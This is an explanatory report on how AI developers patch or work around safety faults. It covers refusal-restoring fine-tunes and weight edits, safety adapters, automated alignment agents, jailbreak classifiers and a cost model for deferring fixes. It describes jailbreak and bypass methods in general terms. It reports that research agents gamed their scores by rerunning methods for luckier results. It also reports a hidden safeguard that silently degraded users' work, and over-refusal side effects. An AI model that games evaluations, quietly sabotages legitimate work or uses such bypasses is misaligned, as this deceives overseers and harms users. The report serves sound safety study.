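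*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic defended its original choice of a hidden safeguard. The company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one can have a narrower target, which let it launch quickly with very few false positives.

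If each new wording of a forbidden request has a 5% chance of getting past a classifier, an attacker who sees a notice after every failure needs only about 14 attempts for an even chance of success, and knows at once when one has worked. The developer has to widen the margin to make up for this. If the safeguard gives no notice, the attacker gets a plausible answer every time and has to find out by experiment whether it is any good.

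An honest user is in the same position but has much less reason to suspect anything. A researcher whose project the classifier had wrongly flagged could spend days on a training pipeline that Fable 5 had quietly made worse. Users can't report false positives they can't see, so Anthropic would also have lost the complaints that help it find mistakes. Biology users complained loudly because they could see the fallback. Outsiders had only Anthropic's own estimate of 0.03% for the hidden safeguard, which covers correct and mistaken interventions together.

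Anthropic kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company cited its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing systems, and the risk of helping foreign adversaries catch up with the United States in AI. Willison welcomed the notices but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusal.

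Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version, but it gave no estimate of how many.

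## Can a model be repaired between training runs?

A developer can sometimes repair a released model without waiting for the next full training run. OpenAI did this when it trained its Atlas browser agent against a new class of prompt injections. Such repairs change the weights only slightly, and the training can take minutes.

A developer can briefly fine-tune the released model on a few examples of the right answer. The developer can also train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones, or skip training and edit the weights directly, usually to strengthen the internal signal that makes the model refuse.

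An adapter is small because it stores the change to a grid of weights as the product of two thin grids. In a model with 7 billion weights, a typical grid is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. If the thin grids are each 16 numbers wide, the adapter needs about 131,000 numbers to store the change, less than 1% as many. The original weights stay as they were, so engineers can detach the adapter if it causes trouble.

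### Restoring refusals with one example

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which can strip out its safety training. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tried to undo this damage with as little training as possible.

The researchers deliberately damaged several models, for example by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then collected 256 other harmful requests and had an undamaged model write a refusal to each. An algorithm searched these pairs for the one that best moved the damaged model's answers to harmful requests back towards the original model's, without changing its answers to ordinary tasks. It chose a question about bypassing system security checks, paired with a two-sentence refusal. Ten passes of training on that pair took one or two minutes of GPU time.

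| Model | Harmful requests answered: original | After 100 harmful examples | After the one-example patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The patched models did almost as well as before on tasks customers might have trained them for, such as writing database queries. The method also worked on GPT-4.1 with ten training examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts. Fine-tuning on harmless database queries had raised GPT-4.1's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 12.4%, and the ten examples brought it back to 0%.

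One example can be enough to repair a model because refusals to very different requests seem to require nearly the same change to the weights. Zhang, He and colleagues compared the change computed from one general refusal with the average change computed from the whole set, and found that they overlapped by more than 80% in most cases. But a damaged Llama-2 model repaired with a refusal about malware still answered 16.4% of harmful requests, while one repaired with either of the two best general refusals answered none. Adding more examples barely improved safety and noticeably worsened the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

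The main results don't include a test of harmless requests that look suspicious. This is a serious gap, because the patch teaches the model to flatly refuse a question that a network administrator might reasonably ask.

### Strengthening the refusal signal

As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other to get the refusal direction. Earlier researchers found that removing this direction from the weights makes a model stop refusing.

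Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, did the opposite. They took versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B that other people had fine-tuned on medicine, law or finance, and added the direction back in three steps:

1. They measured the refusal direction in the original model, before the fine-tuning.
2. They ran harmful requests through the fine-tuned model and found the few patterns that accounted for most of one layer's output.
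3. They edited that layer's weights so that it adds more of the refusal direction when its output fits those patterns.

In simplified form, the edited layer produces:

*new output = old output + (strength × match) × refusal direction*

The match is how much of the refusal direction the output already contains, counting only the part that fits the harmful patterns. In an invented example with a strength of 0.5, a harmful request with a match of 4 gets a push of 2 towards refusal, while a harmless one with a match of 0.2 gets 0.1.

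The edit worked best on Gemma. After the edit, the finance version answered 7% of harmful financial requests, down from 72%. GCG, an automated attack that searches for odd strings of text that break a model's refusals, succeeded 1% of the time, down from 66%. The edit worked less well on Llama, where GCG still succeeded 47% of the time on the finance version, down from 62%, and two other attacks succeeded exactly as often as before.

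False refusals rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, compared with average increases of 7.5 to 94 points for five rival methods. But the test used 1,000 everyday instructions, and Meta's Llama 2 experiments showed that a model can accept such instructions and still refuse many harmless requests that sound dangerous. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the edited models would respond to a toxicologist. The finance version of Gemma also lost 5 points on a test of yes-or-no questions about short texts.

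Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, packaged a similar edit as an adapter. They measure a direction once in an original model, which took a minute or two for the smallest models, and attach the same adapter to any model fine-tuned from it. In the version they highlight, the adapter amplifies each layer's existing output along the direction by 20% in small models and 40% in larger ones. Operators can remove the adapter without retraining.

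They tested this on 20 public variants of four models, using 15 benchmarks that covered over-refusal as well as safety. The table gives the average change in each score, in percentage points. Higher is better in every column.

| Original model | Safety | Resistance to cyber misuse | Harmless requests accepted | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
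| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The largest model gained 5.6 points of safety and lost 7.6 points of willingness to help, which many developers would consider a bad trade. Three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B variants ended up worse overall, which the averages hide.

The drop in accepted harmless requests came partly from the harmless examples used to compute the direction. When Han and Takahashi replaced those examples with everyday instructions, one variant went from accepting 4.8 points fewer harmless requests to accepting 1.2 points more. A second variant also improved, but its safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

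All these numbers are rough. Three AI judges scored the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. Scoring with one judge could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. Neither the judges nor the benchmarks covered an attacker who adapts to the patch.

### Why a new fault is harder

All three methods mostly restored safety that later fine-tuning had removed from a model, and most of the tests used small open models. Chhabra and colleagues tested a simpler version of their edit on a medical Llama model. It cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 4% when it used the original model's refusal direction, but only to 25% when it used the fine-tuned model's own. A new fault in a frontier model is harder to repair because the developer has no good earlier copy to work from, as when its newest model has always given dangerous advice in the nurse stories.

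Repairs also tend to return a model only to about its original level of safety. Mistral answered 23.6% of harmful requests before it was damaged and still answered 16.4% after the one-example patch. The adapters, however, raised average safety above that of the original models in all four families.

But a stronger refusal signal helps only when refusing is the right answer. A patch that made the chatbot refuse the nurse story would fail the novelist who asked for the story. Amplifying the signal also does little if the model doesn't register the story as dangerous. Fixing this finding requires training on good examples, and the developer then has to work out whether the training fixed the whole class of failures or only those examples.

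### The example or the whole class?

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent, also called A3, that starts from a single bad answer and tries to find the wider class of requests that trigger the same fault. The agent first hypothesizes why the request produced that answer. It then makes new hypotheses by changing at most two things about an old one, such as the topic or the structure of the conversation. For each hypothesis it writes 20 requests that should trigger the fault and 20 harmless lookalikes. Ten rounds produce 50 to 60 hypotheses, or roughly 1,000 to 1,200 requests of each kind.

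A3 sets aside about a tenth of the hypotheses, chosen to be unlike the rest, for a final test. It trains an adapter on the others, mixed with ordinary training data, and tries 30 combinations of settings. It aims for a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than one point on general tests, with as little overcorrection as possible.

One of the three faults it worked on was sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer. After training, Qwen-2.5-7B failed on 5.3% of the set-aside requests, just over the target, and wrongly resisted a valid correction 1.1% of the time. But on other researchers' sycophancy benchmark, its sycophancy rate fell only from 68% to 42%. The two tests don't measure exactly the same thing, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a developer's own variants may cover less of the class than they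 seem to.

The method also worked poorly on a second model. When Zhang, Sleight and Benton trained Llama-3.1-8B with settings that had suited Qwen, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. To prevent this, A3 had to use ordinary data for 85% of the training, and the failure rate for sycophancy then fell by only a little over two points. They advise adding safety data to the general post-training mix instead of training a finished model further, which in practice means waiting for the next training run.

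### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a much larger experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten faults out of small open models, which had between 2 billion and 7 billion weights. The faults were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) and concealing uncertainty.

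Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method and wrote it up before seeing any score. A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The rules barred agents from training on test questions and from copying a stronger model's answers.

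For each fault, the agents could try to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed, so a model that went from 60% to 80% scored 50%. The overall score was the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark, 50% on another and none on a third therefore scored zero overall.

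The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also beat the untrained model for all ten faults on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and generally kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

In a side experiment, fixes developed against a single benchmark mostly failed to carry over to other tests of the same class of attack. One team of agents worked against only one prompt-injection benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so on the second it left the model worse than before. Three teams each worked against a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods made almost no average difference on the related tests they hadn't worked against.

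This is strong evidence that a fix tested against only one kind of attack may cover little else, at least for small models.

### Did the agents beat human researchers?

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had published on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

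The comparison favours the agents because they could try, fail and adjust, while the human researchers proposed an idea once and never saw how it scored. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The headline chart for deception is also easy to misread. Anthropic compares the 85% of the gap that Claude closed with 20% for the human researchers, but the 20% is the average of six people's ideas. Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human idea.

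An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding GPUs, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. The saving per fault is therefore far smaller than the hourly rates suggest, but the agents are still much better value because they produce a long series of tested attempts, while the researcher produces one untested idea.

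The agent's score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap, and random error typically moved each score by 5 points, the top score would be around 63%. Some agents exploited this by rerunning the same method to get a luckier score. A second monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those involved such reruns. None of the confirmed cheats became a reported result.

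Results from the held-out benchmark and Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in long conversations, make it very likely that the improvements were real, though they also suggest that much of the late progress was not. For deception, the winning method did no better in Petri's conversations than a method from the middle of the ranking.

### Small losses and extra refusals

Before accepting a method, the scoring program tested the trained model on 300 questions from MMLU (general knowledge), 200 maths problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval (following precise instructions). It rejected a method only if a score had clearly fallen, which with so few questions meant a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

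Smaller losses got through, and the IFEval score fell for all ten winning methods. On five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points, so a chatbot would ignore an instruction in about one more request out of every ten, which is noticeably worse. Each drop could be chance on its own, but if the tests were independent, all ten would fall by luck only about once in a thousand tries. The tests weren't fully independent, since they used the same prompts, but the pattern is convincing enough that Anthropic's statement that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities" is too generous.

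None of these three checks measures over-refusal. Chen and colleagues did measure it in some experiments and found it was the main drawback of making models safer. In the jailbreak experiment with single benchmarks, the methods that failed a separate over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap on one benchmark, while the methods that passed closed 28.6%. One trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

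In two longer experiments, agents worked for a week on models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. On the smaller model, 69 of the 73 rejected methods failed the over-refusal check. The best rejected method scored 48.0, and the best accepted method scored 21.6. In each experiment, 12 agents used eight GPUs each, or about 16,000 GPU-hours in total, so the compute needed for a repair rises steeply with the size of the model.

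The closest test to repairing a frontier model used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, agents built on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, against 72% for the released model. This is impressive, although the agents were optimising for that same audit. It is also better evidence about replacing part of post-training than about patching a finished model.

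Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That matters little for patching a model already in use, but a lot for training the next version, because the patch's examples would go into post-training and later rewards could undo their effect. The Nerdy reward would have done this to any goblin-free examples.

### What such tools leave to people

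Automated agents can do much of the slow work of proposing a repair, training it and trying again, and they reduce the need for scarce human labels. About three-quarters of the agents' methods took training data from the target model's own answers, and the typical training set had between 300 and 2,800 examples.

The agents still depend on good benchmarks. For each benchmark in the August study, people read about 25 examples and 25 model answers before accepting it. Chen and colleagues also left out any model that already scored above 90% on one of a fault's benchmarks, because there was too little room to improve. They therefore studied only common faults. A fault as rare as GPT-5.6 Sol's harassment would probably never appear in a benchmark of 200 questions, so the agents would have nothing to work on.

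A3 needs only one bad example because it writes its own tests, but another Claude model grades the answers. The agents in the August study had tests that people had checked, and far more freedom over how to train. When Chen and colleagues limited the agents to supervised fine-tuning, the method A3 mainly uses, the agents closed at most 6.0% of the sycophancy gap, compared with 26.4% without the limit.

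Either tool could probably produce a candidate repair for the nurse stories within a few days, but the pharmacists would still have to judge the advice.

The retest would also have to use a test that played no part in the search. Once a developer uses a held-out test to choose between repairs, its results are biased towards repairs that did well on it by chance. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmark to pick among the leading methods, so they needed Petri as a fresh check. A developer that ran a search like this for every finding would use up tests faster than people now write them, and would need more time from outside testers, who are already scarce.

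## What can be done without changing the model?

While a developer waits for a training run, it can protect users by changing the system around the model instead of the weights, usually in one of seven ways.

| Measure | Time to deploy | What it covers | Main side effect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt instruction | Hours | Behaviour the model can correct when told to | Can distort harmless answers | The model ignores it, or someone runs the model without it |
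| Pattern filter | Hours | Requests worded like known attacks | Blocks harmless text that contains the pattern | A small change of wording gets past it |
| New or retrained safety classifier | A day to a few weeks | A whole class of requests, if the training data covers it | Blocks harmless requests and uses extra computing | It misses unfamiliar attacks |
| Sending risky requests to a weaker model | Minutes, if a classifier already exists | Harm that only the stronger model could do | Worse answers for people flagged by mistake | The classifier misses the request, or the weaker model does the harm itself |
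| Switching off a feature | Minutes to hours | Everything that depends on the feature | Everyone loses the feature | The fault also occurs elsewhere |
| Rollback | About a day | Faults that came in with the last update | Users lose the update's improvements | The earlier version has the fault too |
| Access limits | Immediate for everyone, longer if staff vet people one by one | Misuse by people outside the permitted group | Shuts out legitimate users | A permitted user misuses the model |

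Developers rarely publish how long these measures take, so the times for filters, routing and feature switches are estimates.

### Instructions and filters

A system-prompt instruction is quick to add or change because it is only text. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions in one night when GPT-4o began flattering its users. For the nurse stories, a developer might add a line telling the model to have any medical character give sound advice. That would also cover film scripts and doctors' letters, but it would spoil a thriller in which a careless doctor causes a death. An instruction is a weak defence against a determined attacker, who can argue against it in a request. It also works only in products that include it, which is why GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins on Arena.

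A pattern filter blocks any request that matches one of a list of text patterns. It works well against attacks that people copy word for word. It would stop very few of the nurse stories, because they share no fixed wording. A pattern loose enough to match most of them, such as any mention of a nurse and a dose, would also block a nursing student's homework questions.

### Weaker models, missing features and older versions

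OpenAI and Anthropic send some risky requests to a weaker model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors check requests to GPT-5.3-Codex for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes a similar arrangement for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, although the safeguards block some requests outright. For some GPT-5.6 requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI runs extra checks that take time, and the user can retry with a faster, less capable model.

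Routing requests to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability, but not for the nurse stories, because a weaker model would probably give worse medical advice. The weaker model may also be easier to attack, as in the Fable 5.1 test, where every successful attack came through the fallback model's answers.

Routing can also hide which model gave an answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded each switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, so outside evaluators of Fable 5 had to search the logs to separate the two models' work. A developer that forgot to do this in a retest could credit a model fix with an improvement that came from a different model.

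Switching off a feature can stop a fault completely, but it takes the feature away from everyone. Turning off image uploads, for example, would have stopped Microsoft's picture jailbreak. This works less well once a fault has spread beyond the feature. GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. Some abilities, such as the storytelling behind the nurse stories, can't be switched off at all.

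Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault. OpenAI could undo the update that made GPT-4o flatter users because the previous version behaved better, but the nurse fault may go back several versions.

### Limiting who has access

When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, nobody could use it for 19 days. Suspending a model prevents all misuse but also blocks all legitimate use, so developers usually try instead to determine which users should have access.

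OpenAI does this for cybersecurity with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It vets people who defend computer systems, and its classifiers then block fewer of their requests for authorised work. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI also invited security researchers who needed a more permissive model to apply for a separate, invite-only programme. Access now has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. On GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue customers still get the standard safeguards, which OpenAI relaxes only for requests with Red access approved and switched on. OpenAI may temporarily limit an account's access while it reviews suspicious activity, and it acknowledges that it sometimes flags legitimate security research.

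Access levels let one model serve people with different needs, but vetting users takes staff, and an approved user can still be dishonest. Access levels don't help with the nurse stories, since anyone may ask a chatbot for a story.

### Building a repair from a few attacks

A new classifier usually takes longer than the other measures because someone has to collect attacks to train it on. In *Rapid Response* (November 2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how few attacks a developer needs. They reasoned that because no defence stops every jailbreak, developers should watch for new ones and block each whole class after seeing a handful of examples.

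The researchers guarded three models, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that checked each request before the model answered it. They attacked the guarded models with six published kinds of jailbreak and gave the defence a few successful examples of each, in some runs only one. They then prompted a language model to write 1,000 variants of each kind that kept the style of the attack but changed the harmful request. Some of the variants no longer asked for anything harmful.

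Peng and colleagues tried five ways of turning this material into a repair. They tested each on familiar attacks and on new variants. The familiar attacks used the same six kinds of jailbreak with different harmful requests, while the new variants changed the jailbreak itself, as an attacker might after being blocked.

| Method | How it uses the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks but not a set of harmless requests | Cut familiar attacks more than 15-fold from one example of each kind, but did much worse on new variants |
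| Fine-tuned guard | Llama Guard trains further on the attacks and an equal number of harmless requests | Cut familiar attacks more than 240-fold and new variants more than 15-fold from one example of each kind |
| Embedding | A small model turns each request into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learns from the lists | Did much worse on new variants than on familiar attacks |
| Few-shot guard | Llama Guard sees the five known attacks most like each new request | Lost less on new variants than the pattern filter and the embedding method |
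| Defence prompt | A language model writes a reminder that the system adds to the user's request | Sometimes did better on new variants than on familiar attacks |

The fine-tuned guard's results amount to a 99.6% cut in the success of familiar attacks and a 93.6% cut for new variants.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. The fine-tuned guard had the smallest increase, partly because Peng and colleagues reset its threshold after training to keep the refusal rate where it had been. They also think the guard had probably never trained on WildChat, the source of the harmless requests, so some of its gain may have come from adapting to that kind of text. WildChat also consists mostly of everyday questions, which are easy for a guard to classify.

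### Why fine-tuning the guard did best

The fine-tuned guard gained the most from the generated variants. When it trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over familiar attacks and new variants. With 1,000 attempted variants of each kind, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The rate only roughly halved for the pattern filter and the embedding method, and it barely improved for the defence prompt.

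This is probably because the methods differ in how much they can learn. A text pattern describes wording, so more variants only add more patterns, and a new attack can be worded differently from all of them. The embedding method trains only a simple classifier on fixed embeddings, and the few-shot guard is given five attacks at a time. Fine-tuning changes the guard's weights using 10,000 to 12,000 examples, half of them harmless, so the guard can learn what many variants have in common. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants also cut the fine-tuned guard's remaining attack success by about 40%, though the improvement from model to model was uneven.

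Without generated variants, the defence prompt did better than both the pattern filter and the fine-tuned guard. A developer with a single example and no time might therefore add a defence prompt first and replace it when the retrained guard is ready.

The experiment measured the response in examples rather than hours, and the defence was given successful attacks that a real developer would have to notice. Peng and colleagues assume that a check can recognise a jailbroken answer only after the user has received it, so the first attackers always succeed. If 30 people a day use a jailbreak, and a developer takes two days to notice it and one more to retrain the guard, about 90 people get an answer. That is tolerable if the answers are rude poems, but Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer could cause serious harm. They also warn that attackers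 who know how the repair works may be able to design attacks around it.

### What later tests found

Later work mostly supports the idea. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) trained a guard a little more after each wave of unfamiliar jailbreaks. The guard reached its best detection rate for each wave after two to 38 small updates, with a median of two. That is very fast, although the best rate for a given wave may still be poor.

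The most useful evidence comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system used in a working product. Since April 2026, it has been the main way that Sangfor, a security company, updates the guard it sells. Staff previously found each attack, labelled new data and retrained the guard by hand, and could handle three or four new threats a month. The new system handled 15 in two months, and staff had to take over only one. It adapts the guard in 16 to 24 hours with about two hours of human effort, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process.

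The system starts from at least 30 examples of a threat and writes about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat is a new style of attack, it also rewrites harmless requests in that style, so that the guard doesn't learn to block the style itself. It then checks which examples the current guard gets wrong. Ming and colleagues found that a guard facing an unfamiliar threat tends to make mostly one kind of mistake, either blocking too much or blocking too little, so the system shifts the training set towards examples that the guard gets wrong in that way. When they reversed this shift, the retrained guard did worse.

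These are Sangfor's own figures, and its employees co-wrote the paper. The 16 to 24 hours probably exclude the time it takes to notice a threat, because each round begins only after staff have confirmed one. Sangfor's staff still collect new attack styles by hand from customers, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums. For new harmful topics, software picks out conversations that are very different from anything in the training data, but it shows people only clusters of 30 or more, so a rare harm could go unnoticed for a long time.

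*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system meant to work without people. It searches for new public jailbreak datasets at set intervals, such as weekly or monthly, and chooses among them partly by popularity. This takes little effort, but an attack has to become fairly well known before the system can find it.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

In *Rapid Response*, the defence knew that new attacks had arrived. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to a detector that nobody updates. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023 and trained a small detector on the first month's data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% after nine more months.

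Retraining the detector every week almost entirely solved the problem. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the weekly detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, while one that was never retrained caught 95.8%. Weekly retraining worked just as well without human labels, with each week's version labelling the next week's requests and training on those labels. The jailbreaks changed slowly enough that these labels were nearly always right.

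Self-labelling worked much less well when the detector started with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month. The table shows the share of jailbreaks the detector then caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

| Source of labels | Retrained weekly | Retrained monthly | Retrained every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Its own labels | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
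| No retraining | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

When the detector was retrained on human labels, the retraining interval hardly mattered. When it was retrained on its own labels, it gained almost nothing unless this happened weekly. When Piet and colleagues allowed a 1% false positive rate, even weekly retraining on its own labels was slightly worse than leaving the detector alone, at 97.5% against 98.0%. A detector that starts with too little data trains on its own labelling errors, so a developer with a small labelling budget should probably spend most of it at the beginning.

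These results are probably optimistic. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 prompts on one website, which the researchers sampled according to users' votes, so the detector was tested on the same prompts repeatedly. The attackers also weren't trying to evade this detector.

The detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks of two automated kinds that were missing from its training data. A second method, active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It starts from a request that has already produced a harmful answer, replaces the harmful part with ten other harmful questions, and checks whether the model answers those too. This needs extra model calls and wrongly flags about 1% of harmless requests, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

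### When new training data is not enough

Some findings call for a different safeguard, no matter how many examples the developer collects. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of testing in which the two government institutes attacked several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers before and after release.

Anthropic patched the prompt-injection weaknesses that the testers found in its early classifiers, and it improved its detection and filtering in response to attacks that disguised harmful text. One universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges in a way that the standard detection methods missed, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness instead of blocking that one attack. The testers also built a system that improves attacks automatically and used it to turn a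 weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

A patch is enough when the classifier could have recognised the attack with better examples. If the classifier's input leaves out the text that would reveal the attack, more examples won't help much, and the developer has to change the input. In January 2026, Anthropic described a classifier that processes the question and answer together, a change of this kind that may have come partly from this finding. Anthropic doesn't say how long either kind of repair took.

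The testers had access to early prototypes, versions of the models without safeguards, and the classifiers' scores. That access, which outside researchers rarely get, probably helped them find structural weaknesses.

An interim measure can also fail because of a software bug. During the bug bounty on Anthropic's prototype classifiers, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues found that a programming error had let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The classifier had worked correctly, so retraining it would not have fixed the problem.

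### How a stopgap becomes permanent

An interim measure that works makes the model fix less urgent. Suppose a fault causes 200 bad answers a week and a new filter cuts this to 20. A fault that causes 50 a week now comes first, and next cycle there will probably be another like it. Each decision is sensible, but the filtered fault may never be fixed in the model. Attackers may also adapt to the filter. Unless somebody measures again, the fault could be causing 100 bad answers a week and still be ranked as if it caused 20.

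Stopgaps also accumulate. If ten filters each block a different 0.5% of harmless requests, together they block 5%. Before removing a stopgap, a team has to test whether the newest model still needs it, and the result may depend on which others are on. Ten stopgaps have 1,024 possible combinations, which is more than a team will test. A simple precaution is to give each stopgap an owner and a date for checking whether the fault still occurs without it.

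A stopgap doesn't protect copies of the model that run without it. People who download an open model such as Phi-3 can leave out any filter the developer supplies, and so could anyone who stole a closed model's weights.

But there are good reasons to treat classifiers as a long-term layer of defence. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a large model is so slow and expensive that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, while a separate detector can keep up. When a new threat appears, Sharma and colleagues can rewrite the rules in their constitution and generate new training data from them. Ming and colleagues add that a model's own safety training offers no further protection once an attacker gets past it.

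Sometimes the developer also has a reason to keep the ability in the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and Mythos 5's users need cybersecurity skills that Anthropic doesn't want to offer everyone. Training the model to refuse this cybersecurity work would mean maintaining two models, so putting the restriction outside the weights is simpler. Lacsina reports in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that when Fable 5 returned in July, the layer around it had changed and the underlying model was essentially the same.

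This case is strongest for deliberate misuse of a narrow subject, where a refusal is an acceptable answer. Even there, a classifier needs constant work. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but within three days of the launch the government had Amazon's report of a narrower bypass. The case is much weaker for the nurse stories, because the novelist needs a story with sound advice and a classifier can only withhold one with bad advice.

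## Which findings are fixed, deferred or left alone?

A developer with a confirmed finding can repair the model at once, put an interim measure in front of the fault until the next training run, or just wait for that run. It can also decide never to repair the fault. Four costs determine which choice is cheapest:

*total cost = harm while users wait + cost of the repair + harm to other users + expected loss from regressions*

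Harm to other users includes blocking their harmless requests with a filter. The expected loss from regressions is the chance that a repair breaks something multiplied by the damage that would result, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 units is an expected loss of 10 units.

### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A fault causes 10 units of harm a week, and the next training run will deliver a repaired model in 12 weeks. Adding the repair to that run costs 5. A separate fix outside the training cycle takes two weeks, costs 30 to build and has an expected regression loss of 10. A filter would stop 80% of the harm but would also block some harmless requests, at a cost of 1 a week.

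| Choice | Harm while waiting | Repair | Harm to other users | Regressions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next run | 120 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 125 |
| Fix outside the cycle | 20 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Filter, then the next run | 24 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 41 |

Counting the bundled repair's regression loss as zero is a little generous, but the bundle has to go through launch testing whether or not it includes the repair.

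If the filter stops 80% of the harm, it is much cheaper than the separate fix, but if it stops less than about 64%, its total rises above 60 and the separate fix is cheaper. A developer can also use the filter while building the separate fix. At 80%, the two weeks behind the filter cost 6 and the fix costs 40, for a total of 46. This combination is the cheapest choice if the filter stops less than 75% of the harm.

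The amount of harm matters too. With the same filter and the same repair costs, the cheapest choice changes as follows.

| Harm per week | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Wait for the next run without a filter |
| 1.25 to 12.5 | Filter, then the next run |
| Above 12.5 | Filter at once, and fix outside the cycle |

For the least harmful faults, even the bundled repair isn't worth making. A fault that causes 0.1 units of harm a week would cause about 5 units in a year, which is what the repair costs. Because staff and testing time are short, a developer with a growing backlog will also leave alone some findings that would be worth repairing on their own.

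Weekly harm is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and an average can be misleading. A one-in-1,000 chance each week of a disaster that causes 10,000 units of harm also averages 10 units a week, but few people would rely on a filter that fails one time in five to stop it.

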